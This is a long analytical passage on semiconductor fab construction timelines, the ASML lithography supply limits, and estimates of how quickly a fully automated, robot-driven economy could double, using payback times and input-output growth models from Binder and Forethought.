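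Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps over about three months, and small error rates compound. If each of 1,000 steps succeeded for 99.9% of the chips, only 37% would make it through all of them (0.999^1000). At 99.99% per step, 90% would.

A speck of dust 100 nanometres wide can cover several of a chip's finest wires, so fans constantly push filtered air down through the fab's cleanroom. The machines are so sensitive to vibration that companies look for sites away from earthquakes, highways, airports and railways, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). VerWey also cites estimates that a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day and that a leading one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Fabs also need a steady power supply. When the Texas grid failed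 in February 2021, several chip factories shut down for weeks, and Samsung alone lost over $270 million.

Running a fab already takes little manual work. In the newest fabs, carriers on overhead rails move sealed boxes of wafers between machines. People mostly install, maintain and adjust the equipment, so robots would have to learn those jobs.

### Different fabs for different chips

Leading-edge logic fabs make the processors that run AI models. Their processes have names such as "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre", which no longer refer to the size of any particular part. Memory fabs make the chips that hold data while a processor works on it. They use many of the same machines, but their chips have a much more regular, repeating pattern.

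Older-generation fabs make chips with larger features, including those that control motors and manage power. For example, TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, makes image sensors, and the one it is building in Dresden will make chips for cars and industry. A robot needs chips like these as well as an advanced processor.

Packaging plants cut up the finished wafers and connect the chips to each other and to the rest of the device. An AI processor has to sit very close to its memory, which requires advanced packaging. These plants are much cheaper than fabs (the American company Amkor plans one in Arizona for $2 billion), but a shortage of them can still delay the supply of finished chips. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting its customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors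 who could take on some of the work.

### From the decision to full output

TSMC's second fab at Kumamoto will process 15,000 wafers a month with 3-nanometre technology, according to Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026). The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *TSMC, yeni fabrikasında 3 nanometre çipler üretecek*, cites Japanese press reports that the investment will be $17 billion, which is about $1.1 million per wafer of monthly capacity. Under an earlier plan for older technology, TSMC's two Kumamoto fabs were to cost a little over $20 billion together and process 100,000 wafers a month, or roughly $200,000 per wafer of monthly capacity.

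The company first has to decide whether it needs the fab, and a fab that opens during a slump would lose billions. Customers all forecast high demand, but Wei says the total of their forecasts isn't accurate. TSMC therefore checks how quickly its customers' data centres are being built, so that its chips won't end up in storage.

The next step is getting permits, which can take 12 to 18 months for a large fab in the United States, mainly because of the Clean Air Act, according to a 2017 report by presidential advisers cited in *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Federal subsidies can add another environmental review, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, so they could delay the fabs they are meant to attract. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'*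 reports that reviews and local protests have held up plants for Amkor and the memory makers Micron and SK hynix, at a cost of $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year.

Builders then put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom. VerWey puts the shell at 20 to 40% of the cost of a new fab, which would be $3.4 to $6.8 billion at Kumamoto. Most of the remaining $10.2 to $13.6 billion would go to equipment. The German site Hartware, citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reports that TSMC has cut the time to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five (*TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant*, 2026).

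A finished fab building may not be ready for its machines. TSMC had completed construction of its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the company would not start moving in equipment until the fourth quarter. Installing pipes, cables and air systems probably takes up much of the time in between. TSMC is hiring specialists in this kind of work for its American sites, according to Hartware.

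The machines, which the industry calls tools, arrive in pieces. Delivering one of the most advanced lithography systems takes 40 freight containers and three cargo planes. Technicians assemble each tool, connect it to its gases, water and vacuum pumps, and process test wafers until the results match those of a working fab. In Arizona, TSMC plans to start volume production in the second half of 2027, about 9 to 14 months after the first tools arrive.

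Finally, engineers have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

On a new production line with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of chips would work if each covered 1 square centimetre, but only 2% would work if each covered 8, as a large AI processor might. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of the small chips and 45% of the large ones would work. So a fab can make small phone chips profitably long before it can make large processors profitably, unless the processors' designers include spare circuits that can replace faulty ones.

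Low early output is expensive because the tools lose value whether or not they make good chips. An analyst on TSMC's April call noted that the company would finish depreciating some equipment from late 2022 by 2027, which implies a depreciation period of about five years. At that rate, the tools at Kumamoto would lose $2.0 to $2.7 billion of value a year. TSMC expected the start-up of its 2-nanometre process to reduce its company-wide profit margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. On expected third-quarter revenue of about $45 billion, that is $1.4 to $1.8 billion for the quarter.

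| Step | Months | Cost for a $17 billion fab |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for a large American fab | 12–18 | small, apart from the cost of delay |
| Building and cleanroom | 12–15 | $3.4–6.8 billion |
| Installing and qualifying tools, up to volume production | 9–14 | $10.2–13.6 billion |
| Raising output and yield | 12–24 | $2.0–2.7 billion a year in lost equipment value |

The times come from several projects, so the total of 45 to 71 months is only a rough guide. But the two middle steps add up to 21 to 29 months, which fits Wei's two to three years fairly well.

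A new manufacturing process takes even longer. Wei says it now takes five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and ramp it up. For its next process, A14, TSMC was already getting close to 90% yield on test memory chips in July 2026, though volume production isn't due until 2028. Much of the learning therefore happens in a development line before the new fab opens. TSMC also starts its newest processes in Taiwan, near its researchers. A fab that copies an existing process can skip most of the development time, much as a second robot factory could.

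### The same kind of fab in different countries

VerWey collected construction times for about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. On average they took 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The figures don't include time spent on permits or other preparation.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
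| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s. Chinese fabs took 675 days in the 2010s, down from 747 in the decade before, and Taiwanese fabs took 642. The United States also started only 22 projects in the 2010s, compared with 95 in China, so its builders had less practice. But foreign companies such as Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC ran most of China's large advanced fabs, so the Chinese times reflect the conditions for building in China more than the abilities of Chinese chipmakers.

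Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, gives a wider gap in a newer comparison. It puts the total time at 19 months in Taiwan and 38 months in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. It attributes the difference to permits and to American crews not working around the clock. VerWey's figures for the 2010s, which leave out permits, show a gap of only about nine months, so perhaps half of Exyte's 19-month gap comes from work before construction starts.

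Exyte also finds that a fab costs about twice as much to build in the United States. This probably applies to the building and not the tools, which cost much the same everywhere. If the building is 20 to 40% of the total, doubling its cost would make the whole fab 20 to 40% more expensive. A company in a hurry might well pay the extra.

TSMC's own projects show how much the times can vary.

| TSMC fab | Products | Status and planned production |
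|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (new fab) | 3 nm | volume production in the first half of 2027 |
| Arizona 1 | 4 nm | producing and profitable, still ramping up in July 2026 |
| Arizona 2 | 3 nm | tools from late 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Arizona 3 | advanced logic | tools from September 2027 |
| Arizona 4 | advanced logic | site preparation in July 2026 |
| Kumamoto 1, Japan | image sensors and other older-generation chips | producing since late 2024 |
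| Kumamoto 2, Japan | 3 nm | tools and production in 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | chips for cars and industry | under construction, start depends on the market |

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, and it took up to three years to build. An earlier report by TrendForce, a market research firm, said all three big American fab projects were behind schedule. TSMC was a year late in Arizona, Intel had delayed its Ohio plant from 2025 to the end of 2026, and Samsung had delayed its Texas plant to 2025 because it had not received its subsidies.

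TSMC moved volume production at its second Arizona fab up from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers were pressing for chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). If the third fab takes as long as the second to get from first tools to volume production, it will reach that stage in the second half of 2028.

Companies can also choose to delay a fab. According to TrendForce, Wei said in October 2025 that construction of the second Kumamoto fab had begun but that customer demand would determine how fast it ramped up. TSMC then switched the fab from older technology to 3 nanometres, which raised the cost from $12.2 billion to $17 billion. In January 2026 Wei also made the start in Dresden depend on demand, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. Past construction times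 therefore partly reflect demand for chips, and a strong rise in demand could make future construction faster.

TSMC has promised to invest a total of $265 billion in Arizona, including $100 billion added in July 2026. Wei expects that $100 billion to pay for four or more plants, counting both fabs and packaging plants, at an average of at most $25 billion each. The fifth phase of the site was due to break ground on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). On Wei's usual timing, a fab started that day would begin production between late 2028 and late 2029, and reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years.

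### Why new fabs wait for tools

Spending on fabs is rising quickly. TSMC raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, after spending a total of $101 billion over the previous three years. It plans to put 70 to 80% of the money into advanced processes, about 10% into specialty chips, and the rest into packaging, testing and related work. Semiconductor Digest reports that the trade association SEMI expected companies across the industry to start building 18 fabs in 2025, most of which would begin operating in 2026 or 2027. Even with more money, chipmakers have to wait for equipment that hasn't been built yet.

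The scarcest machines are EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Inside each machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin and turns them into a hot gas that gives off the light. Since air and glass absorb this light, it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors and polishes them to within a fraction of a nanometre. ASML can't ship more machines than Zeiss can supply with optics, so both companies have to expand to raise output.

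ASML (2026) has capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028:

65 × 1.3 = about 85 machines in 2027

85 × 1.3 = about 110 machines in 2028

At 30% a year, output doubles about every 2.6 years. Laifual, the reducer maker, expected to double its capacity in one year. ASML also plans 30% annual growth for its immersion machines, from about 130 in 2026. A fab needs these older machines, which print the less demanding layers, as well as the newer type.

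In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 17 EUV machines for $4.59 billion, or about $270 million each (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said ASML no longer expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fully meet demand and was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028 (dpa-AFX, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026). Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030 (IBTimes Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026).

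ASML's 2026 output of EUV machines would be enough for about 16 fabs the size of Kumamoto 2 if all of it went to logic. The real number is lower, because memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter. The estimate of 16 is rough and assumes that each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and that a machine averages 120 exposures an hour, allowing for stops, or about 86,000 in a 30-day month. Each fab needs 15,000 × 20 = 300,000 exposures a month, which takes four machines. The four would cost about $1.1 billion, a small part of the $17 billion, but the fab couldn't make its advanced chips without them.

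Other companies could cause delays too. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make deposition and etching machines, and KLA makes inspection machines. If any of these machines arrives late, wafers pile up waiting for the step it performs. Most of the machines contain pumps, valves and lenses from smaller suppliers, who may be reluctant to expand for a boom that might end.

TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its plans, because it works with toolmakers well in advance. That could be consistent with ASML's warning in October. TSMC is one of the largest buyers and orders early, so a shortage would probably hurt smaller or newer chipmakers first. But even TSMC was trying to get earlier deliveries in April.

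Chipmakers can also get more from the tools and buildings they already have, which can add output much sooner than a new fab. TSMC is converting machines from its 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips, and plans to close two old fabs and use the space for advanced production. ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers, and strong demand for them helped push its third-quarter service revenue about €400 million above its forecast.

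### Musk's Terafab

By April 2026 Elon Musk had announced Terafab, a plan for his companies to make their own chips. When asked about it on TSMC's April call, Wei said there were "no shortcuts" and repeated his figures for how long it takes to build a fab and ramp up production. By those figures, if Musk had started construction that day, Terafab would begin production between spring 2028 and spring 2029 and reach full output between spring 2029 and spring 2031.

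Wei has an interest in discouraging a customer from becoming a competitor, but Terafab would have two disadvantages that TSMC's new fabs don't. It would need a manufacturing process, which takes years to develop unless an established chipmaker such as Intel or Samsung supplies one. It would also have to order EUV machines when ASML already expects to fall short of demand. Musk's money and willingness to take risks could speed up construction, as they did at Tesla's Shanghai car plant, but would do much less to improve a poor yield.

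### What AI and robots could speed up

AI would help most where work is waiting for a decision. An AI system could prepare permit applications in days, adapt the building's design to the site, and reschedule work when a delivery is late. It couldn't shorten a legally required consultation or stop neighbours from objecting, so faster permits would depend on governments. Construction could also continue day and night, first with more shifts of human workers and later with robots. TSMC cut its building time abroad by 17 to 33% as it got to know local suppliers and rules, and AI managers might learn these things much faster.

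Installing and tuning the tools would suit people working under AI direction. An AI system that had followed thousands of installations could help a technician find a leaking gas line or a badly aligned stage, and could adjust hundreds of machines at once. Robots would need very good hands to do all of this alone, because they would have to fit connectors and seals in tight spaces.

Yield is a harder problem because a wafer spends three months in the fab. If engineers change an early step and wait for finished chips to see whether it helped, they can run only four to eight experiments in a row during a ramp of 12 to 24 months. More intelligence doesn't shorten the three months, but it could help engineers learn more from each round by testing many changes in parallel on different wafers. Measuring wafers along the way also helps, because engineers can then catch a fault that appears after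 two weeks without waiting for the final test.

The three months aren't entirely fixed either. Wafers spend much of that time waiting for a free machine, and fabs already rush urgent batches through by letting them skip the queue. A fab could make every wafer faster by keeping more machines idle, but that would waste scarce tools. Some limits are physical. Films take time to grow, and more heat can speed up a reaction but can also damage the layers underneath.

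The table gives a guess at how fast a company could build a copy of an existing fab with very capable AI, crews working around the clock and a government that wanted it built quickly. It assumes the tools are ready when the building is.

| Step | Months now | Months in a fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 12–18 | 0–3 |
| Building and cleanroom | 12–15 | 6–9 |
| Installing and qualifying tools | 9–14 | 4–6 |
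| Raising output and yield | 12–24 | 6–12 |
| Total | 45–71 | 16–30 |

The last step is the least certain. Six months would allow only two full rounds of wafers at today's speed, which might be enough for an exact copy but probably not for a new process.

The assumption about tools matters even more if companies want to build many fabs at once. Suppose Zeiss needed a year to expand its mirror production, ASML then needed a year to turn the extra mirrors into machines, and chipmakers needed another year to install the machines and raise the yield. The first extra chips would arrive three years after the decision to expand, even if the buildings could be ready in one. To shorten that wait, AI systems and robots would have to polish mirrors and assemble lithography machines faster, as well as speed up fab construction.

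## How fast a fully automated industry could double

For a fully automated industry to double, every link in its supply chains would have to double, from iron mines to robot factories. Chipmakers, for example, can't double their output until toolmakers expand, and toolmakers have to wait for mirrors. Estimates that count factories, mines and power plants as well as robots give a doubling time of roughly one to two years, depending mainly on how much of the output goes back into building more. Dividing a robot's cost by its yearly earnings gives only weeks or months because it leaves out everything but the robot.

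### How soon a robot pays for itself

Payback time is the time a machine takes to produce value equal to its own cost. Forethought starts from an American manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. It supposes that a robot could do six times as much work: three times because it works day and night, and twice because an AI system controls it as well as a very productive worker would. If the robot costs $100,000, then:

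$40,000 × 6 = $240,000 of work a year

$100,000 / $240,000 = 0.42 years, or 5 months

Binder assumes a cheaper robot that replaces one worker at $30 an hour, around the clock:

$30 × 8,760 hours = about $263,000 of work a year

$30,000 / $263,000 = 0.11 years, or 6 weeks

The two robots do work of almost equal value, so the results differ almost entirely because of price. At $100,000, Binder's robot would pay for itself in 4.6 months. At $200,000, which is what Agility charges for Digit, it would take nine months. Digit also can't yet do most of what a worker does.

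Both calculations leave out running costs. Electricity should be cheap, since Binder expects a robot to draw about one kilowatt. Servicing would cost more, about 6% of the robot's earnings at the $15,000 a year used earlier for Digit.

The AI system that controls the robot also needs chips. In the first part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that a server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and can replace about 130 workers. At his figure of $70,000 a year per worker, the server would pay for itself in about 17 days. (The post says about a week, which doesn't fit those numbers.) A much larger uncertainty is how much computing it takes to match a person. Binder uses an estimate of a quadrillion calculations a second for the human brain, from a range that spans four orders of magnitude. If the true figure were 100 times higher,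 a server would replace only one or two workers and take nearly five years to pay for itself.

### Why doubling takes longer than payback

If owners could immediately reinvest a robot's earnings in new robots, the robot population would double in less than the payback time, because the new robots would be earning too. With a payback time of five months, the population would grow at a rate of 2.4 a year and double in three and a half months. But earnings only pay for the new robots, which existing factories still have to make.

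The price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of those factories. Suppose a press that stamps robot parts costs $1 million and lasts ten years. Its owner can recover the cost by charging an extra $100,000 a year for the parts. But if the number of presses has to double within a year, somebody has to build a second press now, at the full $1 million. The steel mill that supplies the press has to double too, as do the mine that supplies the mill and the power plant that runs all three.

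Forethought makes a rough correction for this by multiplying the factory cost per robot by the number of years over which owners now spread it, then dividing by the doubling time in years. If owners now spread the cost over ten years, it becomes ten times as high for a one-year doubling time and five times as high for a two-year doubling time. In two years, a robot would also earn back about five times its original price. Construction times also suggest slower doubling. To double in five months, industry would have to build new factories in weeks, but building one usually takes one to two years.

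These corrections raise Forethought's estimate of the doubling time from five months to between one and two years. Forethought then suggests that cheap AI engineers and managers might halve the cost of a robot, which would bring the doubling time back to about a year or less. The halving depends on a guess that human cognitive work makes up half the cost.

The calculation also uses today's wages. The first million robots might well earn $30 an hour each, but adding more would increase the supply of labour and push wages down long before there were a billion.

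Payback time is still useful as an upper limit on how fast an economy can grow. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the idea to energy. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day returns that energy in ten days. An economy that ran on such panels couldn't grow faster than they could replace the energy used to make them, but it could easily grow more slowly if something else held it back. Similarly, if a robot pays for itself in six weeks, robots probably wouldn't be what holds growth back.

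### What manufacturing capital produces in a year

Forethought puts more weight on a simpler comparison between what a factory is worth and the value it produces each year. A $1 billion factory that produces $1 billion of value a year could in principle pay for a copy of itself in a year. If it produced half as much, it would need two years.

For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $2.6 billion of value from $5.4 billion of physical capital, but it must mean trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) puts manufacturing's value added in 2022 at $2.67 trillion. (Value added is what an industry sells minus what it buys from other industries.) The capital figure must be in trillions as well. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a data company's copy of the official tables, shows that construction firms alone held $458 billion of fixed assets that year.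 According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025), all private businesses together held $33.7 trillion outside housing, so $5.4 trillion for manufacturing would be 16% of the total. That is a believable share, though it doesn't confirm the exact figure. The ratio is then:

$5.4 trillion / $2.67 trillion = about 2.0 years

The ratio has probably not changed much since. Manufacturing's value added grew by 8% between 2022 and 2024, and the total stock of private capital by 7%.

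The doubling time would be less than two years, because new factories would start producing before the two years were up. The growth rate would be 2.67 / 5.4, or 0.49 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. But some of the output has to replace equipment that wears out. If 9% of the capital wore out each year, the growth rate would be about 0.40 and the doubling time 1.7 years.

Forethought lengthens its estimate of the doubling time because large factories often take more than a year to build and robots would have to do the work that people do now. It also shortens the estimate because automated factories could run at night, which it thinks would more than make up for the cost of robot labour. Its final estimate is a year or less, mostly because it cuts the doubling time two- to fourfold to account for AI direction. The evidence on management supports that cut only weakly.

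Dividing one total by another has a more basic problem. Much of the manufacturing total comes from factories that make things like cheese, medicine and petrol, and can't make lathes. The total also leaves out the power plants and mines that manufacturers depend on, many of which need far more capital per dollar of output than a factory does. A better estimate has to account for what each industry needs from every other.

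### The balance equation

Input-output tables record these needs. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, his projection was right to within a couple of percentage points.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses three matrices, which are simply large tables with a row for each product and a column for each industry. The letters here are A for inputs, B for capital and D for depreciation:

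- A gives the dollars of each product that an industry uses up for every dollar of its output, such as steel for cars.
- B gives the dollars of each kind of equipment or building that the industry needs in place for every dollar of yearly output.
- D gives the dollars of equipment and buildings that wear out each year, again for every dollar of output.

Let x be the list of what every industry produces in a year. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, all of x goes to one of three uses:

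x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is what the industries use up, and Dx replaces what wears out. The last term is new capital, since an industry growing at rate g must add g times its present capital each year. The von Neumann growth rate is the g at which this equation balances with every industry growing at the same rate.

An economy with only two industries shows how to solve it. Materials plants make inputs such as steel and electricity, while machine plants make all the buildings and equipment, including robots. In this example, labour is free and the numbers are invented.

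| For each $1 of yearly output | Materials plants | Machine plants |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machine parts used up | none | $0.10 |
| Equipment and buildings in place | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Equipment and buildings worn out each year | $0.20 | $0.05 |

Suppose the machine plants produce $100 a year. They use $40 of materials, and the materials plants use a fifth of their own output. If total materials output is m, then:

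m = 0.2m + 40, so m = $50

The machine plants' $100 of output has to cover parts ($10), wear in the materials plants (0.20 × 50 = $10), wear in the machine plants (0.05 × 100 = $5) and growth. The capital in place is 2.00 × 50 + 0.50 × 100 = $150. So:

100 = 10 + 10 + 5 + 150g

g = 75 / 150 = 0.5 a year

The economy doubles every 1.4 years. The same principle applies with hundreds of industries, but a computer has to find the growth rate g. A standard theorem about matrices without negative entries guarantees a single best rate, with one mix of industries that achieves it.

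The example also shows that looking at one kind of machine alone is misleading. The whole system needs two years to produce its own value, but the machine plants alone seem to need only seven months. They have $50 of equipment and make $85 of machines a year, net of parts and their own wear. However, they can't run without materials plants, which hold twice as much equipment.

This example is also consistent with today's slow growth. After the cost of parts, $90 of machine output is left. If people took four-fifths of it as cars and houses, $18 would remain. Replacing worn-out capital would take $15 of that, leaving $3 of new capital, and the economy would grow by 2% a year. Binder says that Americans do consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most reinvestment replaces worn-out capital. Investing much more would do little to speed up growth while workers are scarce.

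### What Binder found

Binder built the matrices from American data for 398 industries. He then added a robot industry and a computing industry, and replaced all human labour with their products. An industry needs about ten cents' worth of robots to replace each dollar of annual physical labour, because a $30,000 robot replaces roughly four full-time workers.

The table gives the annual growth rate after each added complication. "Emergency utilization" means running plants around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last column assumes that plants never stop.

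| | Plants run as they do now | Emergency utilization | Doubling time at emergency utilization | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 |
| With higher mining and energy costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 |
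| With saving based on how people value future consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two levels of utilization, since robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people. The gap between them is large partly because some industries now leave their equipment idle most of the time. He assumes a 40-hour week in construction, so using the same cranes all 168 hours would give 4.2 times the output. His rates also assume that machines wear out with age rather than use. If wear rose in step with output, the free-labour rate would fall by about 0.025 at emergency utilization and by 0.09 at the theoretical maximum.

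Higher mining costs matter mostly because of oil and gas, while metals would slow growth only slightly.

The cost of robots makes little difference to growth. Even if robots were free, growth at emergency utilization would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85. In the fastest-growing economy, robot making would be 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Most of the work of doubling an automated economy would therefore go into the buildings and machines that the robots use. Machinery is 1.1% of the American economy now, so reaching this mix of output would itself take years.

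Binder also tried robots that cost ten times as much and AI that needs ten times as much computing. At emergency utilization, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from 11 to 18 months. At current utilization, the doubling time rises to just over two years. The fall of more than 40% in the growth rate seems significant, although Binder wrote in his August 2026 article that a tenfold increase wouldn't significantly affect it. The result still gives his argument some support, because the assumed cost of $300,000 a robot is more than Agility charges today. But the test covers only part of the uncertainty about computing, since the plausible range extends well beyond a factor of ten.

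Saving has the largest effect of anything in the table. Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society would choose to reinvest:

growth rate = (maximum rate − discount rate) / η

The discount rate measures how much less people value consumption a year from now, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A discount rate of 0.1 and an η of 1.5 reproduce his published results to within about 0.01. With these values, people would reinvest a little over half of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which gives doubling times of 1.4 to 2.8 years at the same discount rate.

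His August article gives a shorter doubling time, 20 months, for an economy that reinvests half its output. That implies a maximum rate of about 0.83 a year, so the estimate seems to leave out most of the effect of mining costs and lags.

Competition might push reinvestment higher. Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests all its output and the other only half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might not let its citizens consume half the output. But reinvesting everything isn't realistic unless the machines' owners care very little about consumption, so the growth rates that assume full reinvestment are best treated as a ceiling.

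### How construction lags slow growth

The construction lag is the delay between committing resources to a new factory and getting output from it. The balance equation assumes this lag is zero.

Suppose an economy has capital K and could add new capital at a rate a if there were no delay. With a delay of T years, the factories that open today are those that the economy could afford T years ago, when it was smaller:

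capital added per year now = a × K(T years ago)

If capital grows steadily at a rate g, then K today is proportional to e^(gt), and K was proportional to e^(g(t − T)) when builders started today's new factories. The equation becomes:

g × e^(gt) = a × e^(g(t − T))

Dividing both sides by e^(gt) gives:

g = a × e^(−gT)

Since g is on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value for g, calculate the right side, and repeat with the result. With a = 0.8 and T = 0.5 years, a first guess of g = 0.8 gives 0.8 × e^(−0.4) = 0.54. Putting 0.54 back in gives 0.61, and 0.61 gives 0.59, where it settles. The six-month delay therefore lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14.

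The table shows other delays, all with a = 0.8.

| Average delay | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* does this for the full matrices, with separate lags for structures and equipment. When both lags are six months, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.58, almost exactly what the simple formula gives. The 0.59 in Binder's main results matches the example above by coincidence. He starts from 0.70, the rate after mining costs, and uses an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

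These lags are shorter than construction times because builders commit resources gradually. In a one-year project, they pour the foundations at the start but install the last machines just before opening, so the average dollar is spent about six months before the factory opens. Binder's main result therefore corresponds to factories that take about a year to build, which is longer than Tesla took in Shanghai but shorter than most Western factories take.

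A chip fab takes much longer. Building and equipping one takes 21 to 29 months, and reaching full output takes another 12 to 24. If spending and output both rise steadily, the average wait between them is about 16 to 26 months. The formula suggests that even if everything in the economy took as long to build as a fab, the economy could still double in about two years.

The formula also assumes that everybody builds the right factories at the right time, which delays this long would make harder. If demand doubled every two years and a plant took nearly four to build and start up, companies would have to begin building for four times the current demand. TSMC already finds its customers' forecasts hard to trust, and wrong forecasts would leave some plants idle while shortages elsewhere slowed the whole industry.

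### How much the calculation can support

The underlying data are from 2017, because the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and officials then need years to assemble the tables. Their age alone probably isn't a serious problem, since steelmaking and construction haven't changed much in a decade. But the tables don't include mass production of humanoids, so Binder had to approximate a robot industry by combining 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% cars and 10% electrical equipment.

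The calculation covers 398 industries, but capital figures exist for only about 70 broad groups, so each industry is assigned the average for its group. A chip fab, for example, is assigned the average capital needs of all computer and electronics makers, many of which only assemble parts. The calculation is therefore a poor test of whether chips would hold back growth.

The problem with the tables is that they add different products together, not that they use dollars. Measuring steel in tonnes throughout would change every entry for steel but not the growth rate. A dollar of machine tools, however, could be a lathe or a press, and the calculation treats the two as substitutes. It also groups scarce machines that have no substitute, such as ASML's lithography systems, with other equipment.

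The value of old equipment could be a bigger source of error. Both Forethought and Binder use net capital, which is what equipment is worth after depreciation. A ten-year-old press might be worth 40% of its original price and still stamp as many parts as when it was new, but copying it would mean making a new press at full cost. In the two-industry example, suppose the $150 of capital was worth 60% of its price when new but worked just as well. A full copy would then cost $250, and growth would fall from 0.5 to about 0.3 a year. The true effect is probably smaller, because old machines break down more often and the official depreciation rates partly reflect that, but it could still add months to the doubling time.

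The calculation also treats the economy as closed, meaning that it has no foreign trade. That is true of the world as a whole. For the United States alone, the calculation assumes that Americans could use typical American methods to make everything they now import. They couldn't quickly start making the most advanced chipmaking tools.

Fixed production methods probably make the estimate too low, since an automated economy could redesign factories built around human workers.

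As a check, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using a simpler set of 45 industries. He set aside Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. Among the other 16, growth rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany (a doubling time of 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (1.0 years), with an average of 0.54. The United States also came out at 0.54, compared with 0.61 from the more detailed tables, so the level of detail changes the answer by about a tenth. Germany's last place is odd, because it makes so much of the world's machinery. Some of the spread may reflect how each country's statisticians value old equipment rather than how fast its industry could grow.

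None of these estimates comes from a peer-reviewed paper. Forethought says it has limited confidence in its methods. Binder published his calculations as a series of online posts and used Claude models for all parts of the project. The appendices contain the derivations and data sources on which his results depend, but he says he wrote them with heavy AI help and that they are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised the post to make the robot and computing costs more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates. Independent economists could repeat the main calculation fairly easily because the American data are public.

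The most important assumption is full automation. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder from Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), replied that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculation starts from a world where machines can already do every job in every mine and factory, and the 2017 tables don't help predict when, or whether, that will happen.

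## Whether chips, power or raw materials would run short

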